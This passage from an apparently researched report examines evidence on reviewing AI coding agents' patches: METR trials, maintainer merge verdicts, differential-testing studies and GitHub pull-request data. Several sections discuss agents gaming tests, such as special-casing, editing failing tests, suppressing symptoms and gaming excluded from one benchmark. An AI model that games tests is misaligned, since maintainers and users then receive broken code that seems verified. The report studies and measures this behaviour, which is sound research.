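Randomisation cannot correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI would save 5 minutes on each of six tasks and 50 minutes on each of the other four, an average saving of 23%. If the developer withholds those four, even a well-run trial will show a saving of only 5%.

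Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks assigned without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the finished tasks would make work without AI look faster than it is. METR therefore thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on the benefit of AI, though it says the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, roughly indicates how large the selection bias could be. It found a 6% speed-up across METR's published data. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in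 the data, which gave an overall speed-up of about 20%. TFD chose the inputs to favour a large effect and offers the figure only as a rough check. The result suggests that selection could hide a substantial speed-up, but a still larger one would require missing tasks unlike those in the data.

METR published no breakdown of activities for the second experiment, so the results don't show whether reviewing became quicker. Total time also became harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. A developer who runs several agents at once loses little time waiting, but still has to read what each one produces. In the first trial, waiting took 4% of the time and reviewing took 9%.

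### Felt and measured speed

Before the first trial, the developers taking part forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they put the saving at 20%. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would have taken them 119 minutes with it, but they would have believed it took 80. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

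The developers could predict which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since the slowdown disappeared on the tasks for which they had predicted the largest savings, but they misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed. Some reported that AI made the work feel easier, which may explain the error, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. The jsdom maintainer found repetitive tasks more engaging with an agent, but did not think they went faster.

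Later self-reported speedups are much higher. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. Taken literally, that is 67% less time per task, far more than anything in the late-2025 experiment. The comparison is loose because the people and tasks differ. Some of the gap may be real, because people with AI take on jobs that it does quickly and that they would otherwise have skipped. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave lower median answers of between 1.4 and 2 times.

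METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap. METR also examined seven people who reported a tenfold or greater gain in value in at least two answers. It could see public work from two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

The tools have since improved, so these results don't prove that today's users are slower than they think. But the first trial is still the only study METR knows of that compared perceived and measured speedups in the same people, and the two differed by about 40 percentage points. If developers can misjudge their total time by that much, their estimates of time spent checking code deserve similar caution.

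### Experiments that time review separately

A limited search found no randomised experiment from 2026 that times review separately from writing. The nearest match is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which follows one company after it told its engineers to double their output with AI. It examines where the additional work went, particularly in code review. This approach can reveal a growing backlog of code awaiting review, which a trial of single tasks cannot. But AI use was not randomly assigned, so other changes at the company could account for some of what happened.

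Vendor data suggest that the burden on reviewers is growing. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites figures from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work. In Faros AI's panel of 22,000 developers, review time grew several times faster than the individual gains from AI. The panel has no randomised comparison group.

METR tried a cheaper approach in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), using a language model to read the logs of coding sessions and estimate how long the work would have taken a person. These estimates can be off by a factor of two or three, so they are far too coarse to detect a few minutes of checking.

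For future trials, METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and designs in which each developer works either always with AI or always without it. It may also go back to giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Developers could then no longer hold back the tasks where AI helps most, and researchers could time different people checking the same patch. But the experiments would be less realistic, because those people would no longer be working on code they have known for five years.

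## Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass the tests

METR's trial did not cover maintainers who receive a finished patch from someone else. Researchers can study that situation by asking someone who knows or has studied the project whether the patch is fit to merge. METR has done this twice, first with its own staff as reviewers and then with maintainers. Other researchers have tested whether patches that pass the tests behave like the human fix for the same issue.

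### None of 15 patches ready to merge

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, describes an agent working alone on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. The tasks had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with basic tools for editing files and running commands. METR scored its work using the tests that the human author had written for the same task, which the agent never saw. The agent's code passed those tests on 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points).

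The researchers then reviewed one attempt per task by hand, excluding attempts in which the agent had found the human's fix on GitHub. None of the 15 patches they judged could be merged as it stood, including the four that had passed every test.

| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests | 91% | 4 of 4 |
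| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor quality | 64% | 2 of 4 |

Every patch had at least three of these faults. Only one of the four passing patches behaved in a subtly wrong way, but all four needed more tests. One task asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting multi-character emoji. The agent's version handles a character count of zero, but the line above has just added one to the count, so it can never be zero. The mistake doesn't affect the results, so a reader has to notice it because no test of the results can.

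The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 patches mergeable. Patches that passed the tests would need an average of 26 minutes and at least 15 minutes. Repairing a passing patch would therefore take about a third as long as the original maintainers had spent on the whole task. These estimates exclude the time needed to find the faults.

These are rough guesses by METR's researchers, who compared each patch with the human version but did not maintain either project. The 26-minute figure is based on four patches. Both projects have exacting standards for tests and documentation, so a less demanding team might have merged some of the patches after a few minutes' work. The researchers looked for special-casing and found none, though an agent that can't see the tests has little opportunity to special-case them.

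### What four maintainers refused

In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which four maintainers judged 296 patches written by five models. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one on pytest, which runs tests. The patches were for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects that scores patches with withheld tests. Going by the counts for each model, 265 of the patches had passed those tests and 31 had failed.

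The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub and either accepted them or asked for changes. They did not know who or what had written each patch, although they may sometimes have guessed. Among the agents' work were 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treats that figure as the best score anyone could expect from such reviewers and divides the agents' results by it. If a is the share of attempts that pass the tests and m the share that maintainers would merge, then

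gap = a − m/0.68.

On average across the five models, about 56% of attempts passed the tests, and maintainers would have merged about 21%. Dividing the merge rate by 0.68 gives about 31%, which is 24.2 points below the pass rate when calculated from unrounded figures.

The same numbers imply that maintainers would have merged about 37% of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of human patches. The agents' rate is about 55% of the human rate, which is the basis for the claim that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' passing patches even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewers. That adjustment is uncertain because it comes from 47 human patches. A simple 95% interval for the human acceptance rate is about 55% to 81%, which puts the adjusted rejection rate between about a third and just over half. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

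Maintainers turned down a third of the patches their own projects had already merged. On average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many refusals probably meant one more round of small changes. Experts also disagree about patches in general. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

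The gap varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so these differences could reflect how strict the individual reviewers were rather than the projects' standards. But the gap appeared in all three projects, and it was similar when a patch only had to be 80% of the way to mergeable.

Two conditions of the study made refusal more likely. The maintainers could not run CI on such old versions of the code, so they had to trust the researchers that the patches had passed, and they were reviewing issues that their projects had settled long ago. METR also made refusal less likely by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault that all four passing patches in the earlier study had.

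A stronger objection is that the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. METR accepts this and does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, since better instructions or a round of comments might remove many of the faults. This matters for judging the models, but revision does less to reduce the work of reviewing, because somebody has to find and explain the fault before an agent can revise its patch, and then check the patch again. The maintainers recorded how long each review took, but the published results don't include those times.

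An agent can also revise its patches against test results, which takes none of the maintainer's time. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, models repaired code using automatically written tests, and the results were then checked with withheld tests. Before revision, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the visible tests, but 50 of those failed the withheld ones. After revision, 251 passed and 64 of those failed. Revision therefore produced 22 more passing patches but only eight more correct ones. For GPT-4o, it produced 22 more passing patches and nine more correct ones. A maintainer who received only the passing patches would have had slightly more correct patches to merge, but a higher proportion of the patches received would have been incorrect.

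### Reasons for refusal

The maintainers chose a main reason for each patch they rejected. One reason was core-function failure, meaning that the patch did not properly resolve the issue or contained bugs. Other reasons were that the patch broke other code or that its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

METR reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found core-function failures in more of its patches. With Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

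Accounts of the study differ in emphasis. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections involved basic functional errors. A commentator in LeadDev, a trade publication, observes that newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had largely stopped making core-function errors. Both can be true, because the first account covers all five models together and the second covers only the most recent.

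Only the rejections for failures of core function or for breaking other code involve patches that are subtly wrong. A patch rejected for quality may work, and the maintainer can often see the problem from the diff alone. The count of functional faults could still be too low, because the maintainers worked without CI and may have missed bugs in patches that they accepted or that they rejected for style.

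Even fewer of the refusals could be due to test gaming. The agents could read and run the project's existing tests, but not the new ones that decided whether they had solved the issue, so they could not edit those tests or copy expected answers from them. In ordinary work, an agent can often see the deciding tests, and any resulting gaming would add to the faults found here.

### Comparing behaviour with the human fix

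Maintainers judge both what a patch does and how it looks. Differential testing checks only what it does, by running two versions of a program on the same input and comparing the results. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) applied it to 877 patches that three agents had written and that had all passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

The benchmark runs only the test files that the human author changed when fixing the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed. A live project's CI would normally catch these failures before a reviewer had to.

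The team built a tool called PatchDiff to find faults that no existing test covers. It looks for functions that the project's tests call directly and that lead to the patched code. It gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes on one version and fails on the other. The tool runs each test 20 times on both versions to discard tests with inconsistent results. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches, or 29.6%. Running all the project's tests had not revealed the difference in 215 of these.

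In one example from SymPy, an algebra library, the program failed to create a point when a certain setting was off because it wrongly reported imaginary coordinates. The human fix corrected the faulty check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the false error but also let the program accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. Wang and colleagues could not tell from the diff alone which patch was right and had to read the definitions of two other functions. The test that PatchDiff generated showed the fault immediately.

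A difference in behaviour is not necessarily an error. The team inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong, four correct and 51 uncertain. In the uncertain cases, the issue did not specify which behaviour was correct. In one, a user reported that saving a figure in the plotting library Matplotlib caused an error. Both patches stopped the error, but the agent's left one part of the figure empty after loading, while the human's kept it available. An outsider can't tell whether that matters, but a maintainer might know immediately.

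Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the issue but broke something else, six fixed only part of it, three made an unrelated harmful change, and two contained plain coding errors. Eight of the 22 were wrong because they added behaviour that the human fix did not have, so Wang and colleagues advise people who check patches to pay more attention to such additions. The SymPy patch comes closest to gaming because it suppresses a symptom, but a programmer who misunderstood the check could have written it in good faith.

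The team used these counts to estimate how many of all the passing patches were wrong. If 22 in every 77 suspicious patches are wrong, then about 74 of the 260 are. Another 23 patches failed the full set of project tests but were not flagged by PatchDiff. Together these come to about 97 of the 877 passing patches, or 11%. This estimate counts every uncertain patch as acceptable. If all the uncertain patches were wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

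In *SWE-ABS*, a newer and much larger study, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and wrote stronger tests for the same tasks. A language model first wrote tests for lines that the human fix affected but the old tests did not reach. It then made slightly faulty versions of the human fix that still passed, and wrote more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%, and reduced the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

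One task was to resolve an issue by changing how Django passes a database password to another program. The human fix converted the password to text first, as the new method requires, but 25 agent patches did not. Those patches work for an ordinary password but fail if somebody has entered it as a number. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a lenient reviewer might call this an oversight in the request, while a strict one would say that the patch's author should have known what the method accepts.

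The team examined 100 rejected patches and found that 47 contained logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. Yu and colleagues think such shallow solutions are consistent with training that rewards passing tests. Training may well contribute, but the data can't separate its effect from ordinary error, because the agents had not seen the tests that their patches initially passed. The classification of the rejected patches also has no separate category for deliberate exploits.

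Maintainers refused about 63 of every 100 passing patches before any adjustment, and the two behavioural studies suggest that 11 to 20 of every 100 were wrong. Even if maintainers noticed every wrong patch, faulty behaviour would account for a sixth to a third of their refusals, or about half if all the uncertain cases in Wang and colleagues' sample were also wrong. These fractions are rough because the studies used different agents and mostly different projects.

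### Tests that reject correct patches

All of these comparisons depend on tests or human fixes that can be too strict. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had recommended to replace SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as possibly faulty. Researchers working with AI agents confirmed problems in 200 of them, and a separate review by five software engineers per task found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

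In some of the broken tasks, the tests checked for details that the instructions never mentioned, such as one particular way of building a feature, so working patches failed. In others, the instructions left out a requirement or were misleading about the intended behaviour. Tests so limited that an incomplete fix could pass were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the AI-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers.

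The audit casts little doubt on the finding that maintainers would refuse about half of the passing patches, because that count excludes any good patches that overly strict tests reject. Such tests could affect the 24-point gap, which assumes that maintainers would refuse every patch that fails. METR checked this assumption with the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. Correcting for that made little difference. However, the researchers did not choose those patches at random, and people had already screened SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair tests.

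Over-strict tests are a greater problem for studies that use the human fix as their standard. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required something specific to the human fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8% figure, which falls to 15.2% if the 53 tasks are left out. They call 53 in 500 a false-negative rate, but Wu and colleagues point out that it is the share of tasks with unsuitable tests, not the share of good patches that the tests reject.

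### Results for newer models

Maintainers judged patches from agents that date from 2024 and 2025, and today's models score far higher on the same benchmark. Vals AI, which has archived SWE-bench Verified, reports that Claude Opus 5 solves at least 90% of the tasks at every level of difficulty. Maintainers would not necessarily merge 90% of its patches. In the March study, their acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score. That evidence is weak, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included only models that led the field when they were released.

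A benchmark from the AI company Snorkel gives some indication for mid-2026. In *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, Ehrenberg (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 59 of the 95 tasks scored (62.1%), but solved only 33 (34.7%) once code quality counted as well. About 44% of the patches that worked therefore fell short on quality. This is close to the adjusted refusal rate in the maintainers' study, but here two language models judged quality, and Snorkel decided what counted as good enough. Ehrenberg excluded attempts in which a model had gamed the tests, which removed five of the original 100 tasks, so gaming can't explain the gap.

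Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source maintainers define what "mergeable" means in their projects for its benchmark, FrontierCode. Each task took about 40 hours of work. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition claims that its grading wrongly accepts 81% fewer patches than SWE-bench Pro's and that even the most capable models struggle to meet the standard. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a patch scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker.

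## Acceptance and review of agents' pull requests

Maintainers in METR's study judged patches, but none of the patches they approved went into a live project. GitHub's public records show whether maintainers merged an agent's PR in their ordinary work, how long it stayed open and who commented on it. These records cover far more PRs than any experiment, but they include only activity on the site, so a maintainer who spends half an hour reading a patch may leave no record except the merge.

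### Finding agent PRs and measuring what happens to them

Researchers have to infer who wrote the code in a pull request (PR) from traces that agents leave. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched PR descriptions for the phrase "Generated with Claude Code", which Anthropic's coding agent adds to the PRs it prepares. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) checked the branch name, the account name and the details of the first commit for signs of a known agent, and labeled a PR human if it found no sign of an agent or another bot. This method mislabels an agent's PR as human if the user removed those signs.

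Farrag (2026) points out in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that many agent PRs come from the accounts of developers who often work on the project. Comparisons between "agent" and "human" PRs therefore often compare two ways of working by the same people. Sets of PRs labelled human can also include some created by bots or agents. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, removed 1,044 such PRs from one set, which left 5,574.

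Most of the studies below use AIDev, a public dataset of PRs by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. *VeeReview* (2026) reports that AIDev contains 932,791 PRs in 116,211 repositories. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 agent PRs from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). For these PRs, AIDev includes the reviews and comments as well as the outcome. It also has a sample of human PRs for comparison.

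The usual measures all have gaps, and none records how many minutes a reviewer spent checking. The merge rate, the share of PRs that enter the project, depends on who filters the work beforehand. A developer who throws away an agent's bad patches before opening a PR will have a high merge rate, and so will one who merges everything into their own project. Time to merge includes nights, weekends and waiting. Comment counts leave out silent approvals but include instructions to the agent, such as a request to fix a merge conflict. Revision rounds count how often a patch or a discussion went back and forth, but don't measure how much work each round took.

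### How often maintainers accept agent PRs

Watanabe and colleagues collected agent PRs from late February to the end of April 2025, the first two months after Claude Code's release. They matched each one with a human PR by the same developer in the same repository, going back as far as April 2024 when necessary. The resulting sample had 567 PRs of each kind from 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent PRs and 91.0% of the human ones, turning down 92 agent PRs and 51 human ones.

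The matching removes differences in reputation between contributors but doesn't make the tasks equal. Of the merged agent PRs that the team classified, 18.8% dealt with tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones. About 40% of these agent PRs served more than one purpose, compared with 12% of the human PRs, and a PR that fixes a bug and also reorganises the code takes more effort to review than one that only fixes the bug.

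Accepted agent and human PRs needed revision about equally often. Maintainers merged 54.9% of the accepted agent PRs and 58.5% of the human ones as submitted, and the revisions to the rest did not differ significantly in size. Of the agent PR revisions that the team examined, 47.7% included a bug fix. If that share holds for all revised agent PRs, about one in five accepted agent PRs had a bug that was fixed between submission and merging. The breakdown covers only agent PRs, so human PRs may have needed just as many bug fixes.

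Acceptance was lower in AIDev's selection from popular repositories. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that 71.5% of the 33,596 PRs had been merged. Codex produced 21,799 of these PRs, and 82.6% of its PRs were merged. The rate was 65% for Cursor, 59% for Claude Code, 54% for Devin and 43% for Copilot. Without Codex, the overall rate falls to 51%.

These differences may have little to do with the quality of the code. A product that opens a PR as soon as it starts a task will have more PRs rejected than one that waits until its user has looked at the patch, even if both write the same code. The type of task also matters, because maintainers merged 84% of documentation PRs but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. An agent that people use mainly for documentation will therefore look better than one they use mainly for bug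 fixes.

### Why maintainers turn agent PRs down

In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, most rejections with a stated reason concerned the project's circumstances, such as the team having chosen another solution or the PR being too large. Ehsani and colleagues reached a similar result with a larger sample of 600 rejected PRs from AIDev, 562 of which were still accessible. They gave each one a main reason for rejection.

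| Main reason | PRs | What it shows about the code |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without meaningful human interaction | 228 | Nothing |
| Duplicate of another PR | 142 | Nothing |
| Failed CI or tests | 99 | The automated checks caught a problem |
| Incorrect or incomplete | 34 | A reviewer found a fault |
| Unwanted feature | 24 | It may work |
| Other, such as the wrong branch or a licence problem | 35 | Usually little |

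Only the 34 incorrect or incomplete PRs, about 6% of the total, clearly involve a fault that a person noticed. This group would include any subtly wrong patches that reviewers caught.

The 6% is probably too low, because a maintainer can see that a patch is wrong and close it without saying why. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) sorted 353 rejected PRs more broadly and found a visible failure by the agent in 35.7%, causes in the project's workflow in 31.2%, and no visible reason in 33.1%. Excluding the unexplained cases, the agent was at fault in just over half. Farrag describes a study by Hindi and colleagues in which functional faults were the most common problem among rejected PRs that had review comments, but most rejected PRs had no comments on the code. The share of rejections that researchers attribute to bad code therefore depends heavily on how they count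 the unexplained ones.

Some rejections have nothing to do with a maintainer's judgement. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejections to failures at the agent's provider, including a case where Copilot hit its usage limit. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), one developer opened a PR as "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this" and then closed it. That study also found seven rejection reasons that appeared only among agent PRs, including a lack of confidence in AI-generated code that no human had properly reviewed or understood. A maintainer who rejects a patch for that reason avoids the work of checking it, but the patch may have been correct.

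Even working out why a PR failed takes time. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 100 person-hours cataloguing why 326 PRs were closed, or roughly 18 minutes per PR.

### How much human review agent PRs receive

Four studies examine how closely people review agent PRs. Duma and colleagues analysed the reviews of all 33,596 agent PRs in AIDev's selection, then compared agent and human PRs in repositories that had both. Agarwal and colleagues also sampled repositories with both kinds of PR, and retrieved the full PR history of 2,860 of them up to February 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers merged PRs at 224 organisations that work on AI. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations, each attached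 to a particular block of changed code, from 300 projects.

| Study | What it counts | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all agent PRs | No recorded review | 61.4% | Not compared |
| Same | Visible human participation in review | 15.9% | Not compared |
| Same, repositories with both kinds | Visible human participation in review | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, mid-2025 | Merged without human review | Over 50% | About 14% |
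| Same, February 2026 | Merged without human review | About 12% | About 14% |
| Same, whole period | No review comments | 50.2% | 37.9% |
| *Comprehension Audits* | Reviewed by a person other than the author | Typically 8.1 points lower | About 80% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Rounds in a conversation that a human reviewer began | 11.8% more | Baseline |

Depending on the row, people review agent PRs much less than human ones, about as much, or slightly more.

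### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which repositories the researchers include. Duma and colleagues found that 61.4% of agent PRs had no recorded review across all the repositories in their selection. In repositories with both agent and human PRs, the share was only 28.9% for agent PRs, slightly lower than the 34.5% for human PRs. In the remaining repositories it was about 74%. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects projects that record little review, and does not show that maintainers treat agents more leniently than people. Duma and colleagues also count a silent approval as no review, since they could not tell the two apart.

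Agarwal and colleagues found that projects at first merged many agent PRs without review but later reviewed them about as often as human PRs. The median time to merge an agent PR rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026, while the median for human PRs rose from about five hours to eight. A dataset from the early months will therefore show much less review than one from 2026. Projects also seem to choose which PRs to leave unreviewed. Among projects that merged PRs without review, 69% of agent PRs about tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of those fixing bugs.

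Even as more projects review agent PRs, individual reviews may become less careful. Agarwal and colleagues cite another 2026 study, *Habituation at the Gate*, which followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more agent code and commented less over time.

Zhong and colleagues found that review conversations about agent code run 11.8% longer, but they measured only conversations that a reviewer had started, so agent PRs can still get less discussion overall. According to Agarwal and colleagues, about 50% of agent PRs and 62% of human PRs attract review comments. If each of those PRs had one conversation, and the conversations about agent code were longer by that amount, a hundred agent PRs would produce about 10% less discussion than a hundred human ones. The samples differ, so this only illustrates how both results can be true. The 11.8% figure also rests on a small part of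 the data, because people reviewing agent code began only 6,519 of the conversations, or 2.3%.

Longer conversations may not mean closer checking either, because some of the comments are developers telling the agent what to do next. Duma and colleagues classified the human comments in repositories with both agent and human PRs, and found that 25.9% of those on agent PRs were commands to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human PRs.

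The hardest choice is whether to count the developer who asked the agent for the patch as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the review and averaged the results with equal weight for each project.

| People who took part in the review | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the developer who opened the PR | 40.1% | 21.5% |
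| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agent PRs get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether the agent counts as a tool or as the author. If it is a tool, the developer who used it is the author and can't independently review the result. Only the last two rows then count as independent review, which gives 25.4% for agent PRs and 48.0% for human ones. If the agent is the author, the developer who invoked it counts as an independent reviewer, so the second row also counts for agent PRs. Their rate of independent review then rises to 65.5%, compared with 48.0% for human PRs.

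Neither definition is right in every case. A developer who knows the code and reads the agent's patch line by line does much of a reviewer's work, though they may share the agent's misunderstanding if they wrote the instructions. Someone new to the project who glances at the patch and submits it adds very little. *On Autopilot?* (2026) gives some reason to worry about the second case. It found that 67.5% of the PRs that people wrote with AI came from developers who did not own the code they were changing, and that projects approved these developers' PRs faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. For PRs written without AI, the pattern was reversed.

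Weighting can also remove a gap. In *Comprehension Audits*, the 8.1-point shortfall disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor instead of by PR. This is probably because a few prolific people submit many AI-written PRs that nobody else reviews, while typical contributors' AI-written work gets about as much review as their other work. The per-PR figure matters more to a company worried about unreviewed code, because each unreviewed patch can do harm, but the per-contributor figure is a better guide to how reviewers react to AI-written code.

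### Volume and difficulty at one company

It is easier to measure how much work reaches each reviewer at a company than in open source, where maintainers come and go and often work on several projects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, uses 196,212 PRs by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged PRs per engineer within a year. By April 2026 each active developer was opening about twice as many PRs as before, and about 90% of PRs carried the company's label for AI-written work.

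The number of PRs grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of PRs that a human reviewer looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

| For every 100 PRs before the goal | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PRs opened | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
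| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People at the company reviewed far more code than before, but the number of PRs they let through without human review also grew about ninefold. Automated reviewers made up for much of the missing human review, as their coverage rose from 19% of PRs to 84%.

Hao He and colleagues say that the load per reviewer doubled, but they divide all PRs by the number of reviewers, including PRs that no person reviewed. For PRs with human review, the load grew to about 1.6 times its earlier level, assuming each PR had as many reviewers as before. Most of the extra work went into approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

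Hao He and colleagues compared PRs by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, to find out whether each AI-written PR was also harder to review. After the goal was set, AI-written PRs drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. They did not go through more rounds of revision, and people were no less likely to review them. The researchers take this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with the PRs, not that authors had more to fix. But the 20% is elapsed time, and some of it may be waiting, because reviewers had more PRs to get through.

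Total review work can be written as

W = N × r × t,

where N is the number of PRs, r the share that a person reviews and t the average time each review takes. At this company N × r grew about 2.4 times. Nobody measured t. Even if the whole 20% delay were time spent reviewing, t would have grown less than 1.2 times, and total work about 2.8 times. Most of the increase would still come from volume. In practice t may even have fallen, since a silent approval can take seconds.

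This comparison adjusts for PR size, so it leaves out the extra work of reviewing longer patches, even though AI-written PRs changed about 56% more lines. The company's label was also not assigned at random, and developers may have used AI for simpler or safer changes. The 20% estimate could therefore be too low or too high as a measure of how hard AI-written code is to check.

The backlog eased mainly because fewer PRs went through full review. Among PRs that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth had taken more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending, so other companies may see smaller increases. But any team that triples its output without hiring reviewers has to shorten reviews, skip some or let the queue grow.

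### Why a merge doesn't prove that a patch is correct

If less review had let many more faults through, the company should have seen more reverts (PRs that undo an earlier change) and more repairs. The share of PRs that were reverts fell slightly. Hao He and colleagues also found that within a week of merging an AI-written PR, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other PRs. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a PR for a new feature, so most of the difference came from people being busier. The gap between the two increases was small enough to be chance.

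This is fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence that the merged patches were correct. Teams revert a change only after someone notices the damage, and a function that gives the wrong answer on rare input may run for months before anyone notices. The researchers could not see which files a later fix touched, who else had to repair the code, or how many faults customers reported. They also point out that the merge rate means less once review becomes lenient or automated. The merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, while human review fell much further.

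Open-source merges have the same weakness. A merge shows that someone with authority allowed the change into the project, but they may have done so after a careful check, after a glance at the CI result, or despite a small fault that could be fixed later. In the behavioural studies of benchmark patches, 11% to 20% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong, and a project that relied only on the same tests would have merged all the wrong ones.

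Refusals don't show how much test gaming there is either, because Ehsani and colleagues' classification of the reasons has no category for it. A reviewer who caught a special-cased patch would probably have called it incorrect, and the researchers would have counted it as an ordinary error. If nobody caught it, the project would have counted it as a success. Most refusals come from duplicates, inactivity, failed checks and changes of plan, so the refusal rate could be high without any gaming or low despite a good deal of it. To find gaming in real projects, researchers have to examine the patches, including any changes agents make to the tests.

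## What coding agents change in the tests

*Testing with Coding Agents* found that agent PRs edit and delete existing tests less often than other PRs in the same project. Changing or deleting a failing test is the quickest way to get rid of it, but this finding suggests that projects don't routinely merge agent PRs that do this. Agents' tests can still pass without checking much, though, and some of the causes aren't visible in the diff.

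### Adding, modifying and deleting tests

The researchers collected 114,134 PRs merged into 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. They used traces such as branch names to identify 18,375 PRs in which one of five coding agents had taken part, and counted the other 95,759 as human. Every repository had at least ten PRs of each kind. Most of the repositories were small, young projects, unlike the popular ones that AIDev studies usually select.

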